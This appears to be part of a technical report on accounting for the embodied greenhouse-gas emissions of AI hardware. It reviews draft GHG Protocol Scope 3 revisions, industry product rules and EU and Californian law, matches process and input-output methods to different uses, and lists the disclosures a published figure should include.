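GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report from March, contains draft proposals that may change before the consultation. The most important one for hybrid assessment would require companies to split their Scope 3 emissions by type of data and show spend-based tonnes separately. Companies could still use input-output data, but readers would see how much of the total depends on it.

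Neither of the two classifications under consideration has a category for hybrid results. A company using the illustrative B200 total of 344 kg would presumably report 284 kg under physical data and 60 kg under spend-based data. But the spend-based category is mainly for factors expressed per unit of money. If an analyst used pyLCAIO to add EXIOBASE data to a factor for copper, the result would be in kilograms of CO2e per kilogram of copper and might not count as spend-based. The draft also has an "unclassified" category for companies that cannot or will not split their totals, which could undermine the classification.

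Another proposal recommends emission factors that leave out no more than 5 per cent of emissions. Many process inventories would fail this test if they miss anything close to the 20 to 50 per cent that researchers cite. A supplier would also need to estimate the missing emissions to show that it passed. Hybrid assessment is one way to combine the specific data that GHG Protocol wants to encourage with the completeness it recommends.

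Companies would also have to report at least 95 per cent of the Scope 3 emissions that the standard requires. They could use any calculation method to show that the omitted emissions are below 5 per cent, so a company that buys accelerators could overestimate its server emissions and wrongly exclude other purchases. Suppose its servers cause 10,000 tonnes and another group of purchases causes 2,000 tonnes, or 17 per cent of the two combined. If a spend-based estimate puts the servers at 60,000 tonnes, the other purchases appear to be only 3 per cent and the company could leave them out. The company should therefore use its best data for servers when it tests what it can exclude.

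The draft would also stop companies from assigning themselves a share of a diversified supplier's total emissions. For example, a buyer could not estimate the emissions from memory chips by dividing Samsung's corporate emissions by its revenue, because Samsung also makes phones and televisions. The buyer could still assign a share of overheads such as research and development, so analysts could include chip design without an input-output table.

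### Product rules for data-centre equipment

Corporate standards leave an analyst many choices in assessing a single server. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, is developing more specific product rules. According to SNIA's *From Fragmented Data to Open Standards*, Meta, Google, Microsoft, AWS and the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM wrote the draft together. It defines hardware categories, sets consistent assessment boundaries and includes scoring for the quality of suppliers' data. SNIA's summary of the draft does not specify whether the rules allow input-output data.

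A separate specification from the Open Compute Project and iMasons, another industry group, encourages vendors to disclose embodied emissions together with their methods and data sources. It accepts life cycle assessment, product footprints and input-output modelling. This flexibility is useful for getting more companies to publish figures, but the figures are unsuitable for ranking products because two vendors using different methods could report different emissions for identical servers.

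Broader product rules also exist, such as DIN's *Product category rules for life cycle assessment of electrical and electronic products* (2026), the German edition of a 2025 international standard. GHG Protocol and ISO are also developing a joint standard for product footprints. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that the working group for this standard met in mid-July.

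### European and Californian law

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to disclose sustainability information. Its climate standard, ESRS E1, requires them to consider the requirements of the GHG Protocol's Scope 3 standard, which covers emissions from making hardware. Independent checks of these reports may become more consistent. In November 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on assurance standards for them, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026).

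European rules for data centres and AI models focus on the use phase. A 2024 regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report data such as energy use, water use and waste heat. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model's energy consumption and the computing resources used to train it. Neither law requires a figure for embodied emissions, although an analyst with the records of computing resources could estimate the hardware's share. A technical report from the standards body CENELEC (2021) recommends practices for the embodied impact of computing, mechanical and electrical equipment, but they are not legally binding.

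California's Senate Bill 253, from 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. The law refers to GHG Protocol guidance and accepts industry averages and proxy data for Scope 3. In July 2026 GHG Protocol described the state's reporting programme as still under development.

| Rule | Includes embodied emissions? | Accepts input-output or hybrid data? |
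|---|---|---|
| Scope 3 standard, 2011 | Yes | Yes |
| Draft Scope 3 revision | Yes | Yes, with spend-based tonnes shown separately |
| Open Compute Project disclosure specification | Yes | Accepts input-output modelling |
| Open Compute Project draft product rules | Yes | Not stated in SNIA's summary |
| EU company reporting | Yes, through Scope 3 | Yes, through the GHG Protocol |
| EU data-centre reporting | No | Not applicable |
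| EU AI Act | No | Not applicable |
| California Senate Bill 253 | Yes, through Scope 3 | Yes |

A company can comply with most of these rules using a rough spend-based estimate, so compliance does not show that a figure is accurate enough for other purposes.

### Matching the method to the use

#### Comparing two servers

A buyer choosing between two servers needs the difference in their emissions more than either total. Suppose process data give 3,000 kg for server A and 3,400 kg for server B. The emissions these inventories omit change the ranking only if A's exceed B's by more than 400 kg. That is unlikely if the servers contain the same accelerators and come from similar factories.

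A buyer comparing two servers, A and B, should use the same process model and boundary for both, then add input-output data only for inputs that differ. Adding emissions based on the sale price would be worse than adding none. If A costs €50,000 more because its seller has a higher margin, a multiplier of 0.3 kg per euro would add 15 tonnes of emissions to A and reverse the ranking for no physical reason.

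#### A company total

A company total has to cover thousands of products, so a mixture of process and spending data like Amazon's is reasonable. The company should use process data for accelerators, memory and storage, and spending data for services and minor parts. In Microsoft's models, chips in the highest-impact parts account for roughly 70 to 85 per cent of a server's footprint, so better data on a few components improve most of the total.

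Such a total can show where a company's emissions occur and, if its methods stay consistent, whether they are rising. It is a poor basis for ranking cloud companies. AWS warns that data-centre operators get different results when they use different methods and assumptions, which is one reason it is helping to pay for common product rules.

#### A national estimate

Input-output tables suit national estimates for electronics as a whole, but their sectors are too broad to isolate AI hardware. To estimate its footprint, it is better to multiply the number of installed accelerators of each type by that type's hybrid footprint and publish the result as a range.

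The OECD's *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications* (2025) argues that policymakers need accurate and reliable measures of AI's impacts, including those from production. For a million B200s, uncertainty about sector detail alone could put the total between 301,000 and 506,000 tonnes, excluding host servers and buildings. That range can help a government decide whether hardware deserves attention, but it is too wide to show whether emissions fell by 5 per cent last year.

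#### A claim about one training run

Assumptions about the hardware's service life and the share of time it is in use can affect the results more than the choice between process and hybrid data. For the Kuma cluster, halving both values quadruples a run's embodied share, while adding a fifth to the hardware footprint for missing inputs raises that share by only a fifth. A developer should therefore publish both values before refining the hardware footprint.

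Accounting rules can also assign different emissions to identical runs. AWS spreads a rack's embodied emissions evenly over its planned life and assigns none to later use. If the planned life were six years, a run in the sixth year would receive a share of the embodied emissions, while an identical run in the seventh would receive none. This is consistent because the full amount has already been assigned to earlier use, but a developer shouldn't advertise the later run as needing no hardware.

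#### A binding limit

Current results are not good enough to set a legal limit on the embodied emissions of an accelerator. With a limit of 300 kg per GPU, the B200 would pass on its process footprint of 284 kg and fail on its hybrid total of 344 kg. Manufacturers would have an incentive to choose the method that gives the lower figure.

A regulator setting an emissions limit would have to prescribe one boundary, one set of databases and one way of allocating emissions, and require independent verification. Consistency between assessors matters more here than including every supplier, so a fixed process boundary is more suitable than a hybrid total. The regulator can set a stricter limit to allow for the emissions outside the boundary.

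A limit based on imec's model would depend partly on the model's assumptions, not only on what happens in a factory. Limits on quantities that chipmakers can measure directly, such as electricity per wafer or the share of fluorinated gases destroyed, would be easier to enforce. They would cover less of the supply chain, but a manufacturer could meet them only by changing production.

### What a published figure should state

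A reader needs the following information to check a figure for AI hardware:

- **Unit and boundary:** whether the figure covers an accelerator, server or data centre, and which equipment, services and life cycle stages it leaves out.
- **Data sources:** the emissions from process data and input-output data separately, with database names, versions and years.
- **Prices:** the amount of money behind each input-output estimate, the currency and year, and whether it is a sale price or a production cost.
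- **Double counting:** which source covers each input and how the analyst removed overlaps.
- **Electricity:** whether factory emissions use the local grid average or the company's power contracts.
- **Use of the hardware:** the service life and share of time in use, for any figure per hour or per training run.
- **Changes and checks:** results under the old and new methods after a switch, and which parts of the figure a third party verified.

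None of this requires a chipmaker to publish die areas, yields or process recipes. Without those, readers can check the boundary and the input-output calculation, but only an independent reviewer with access to the confidential data can check the chip inventory.
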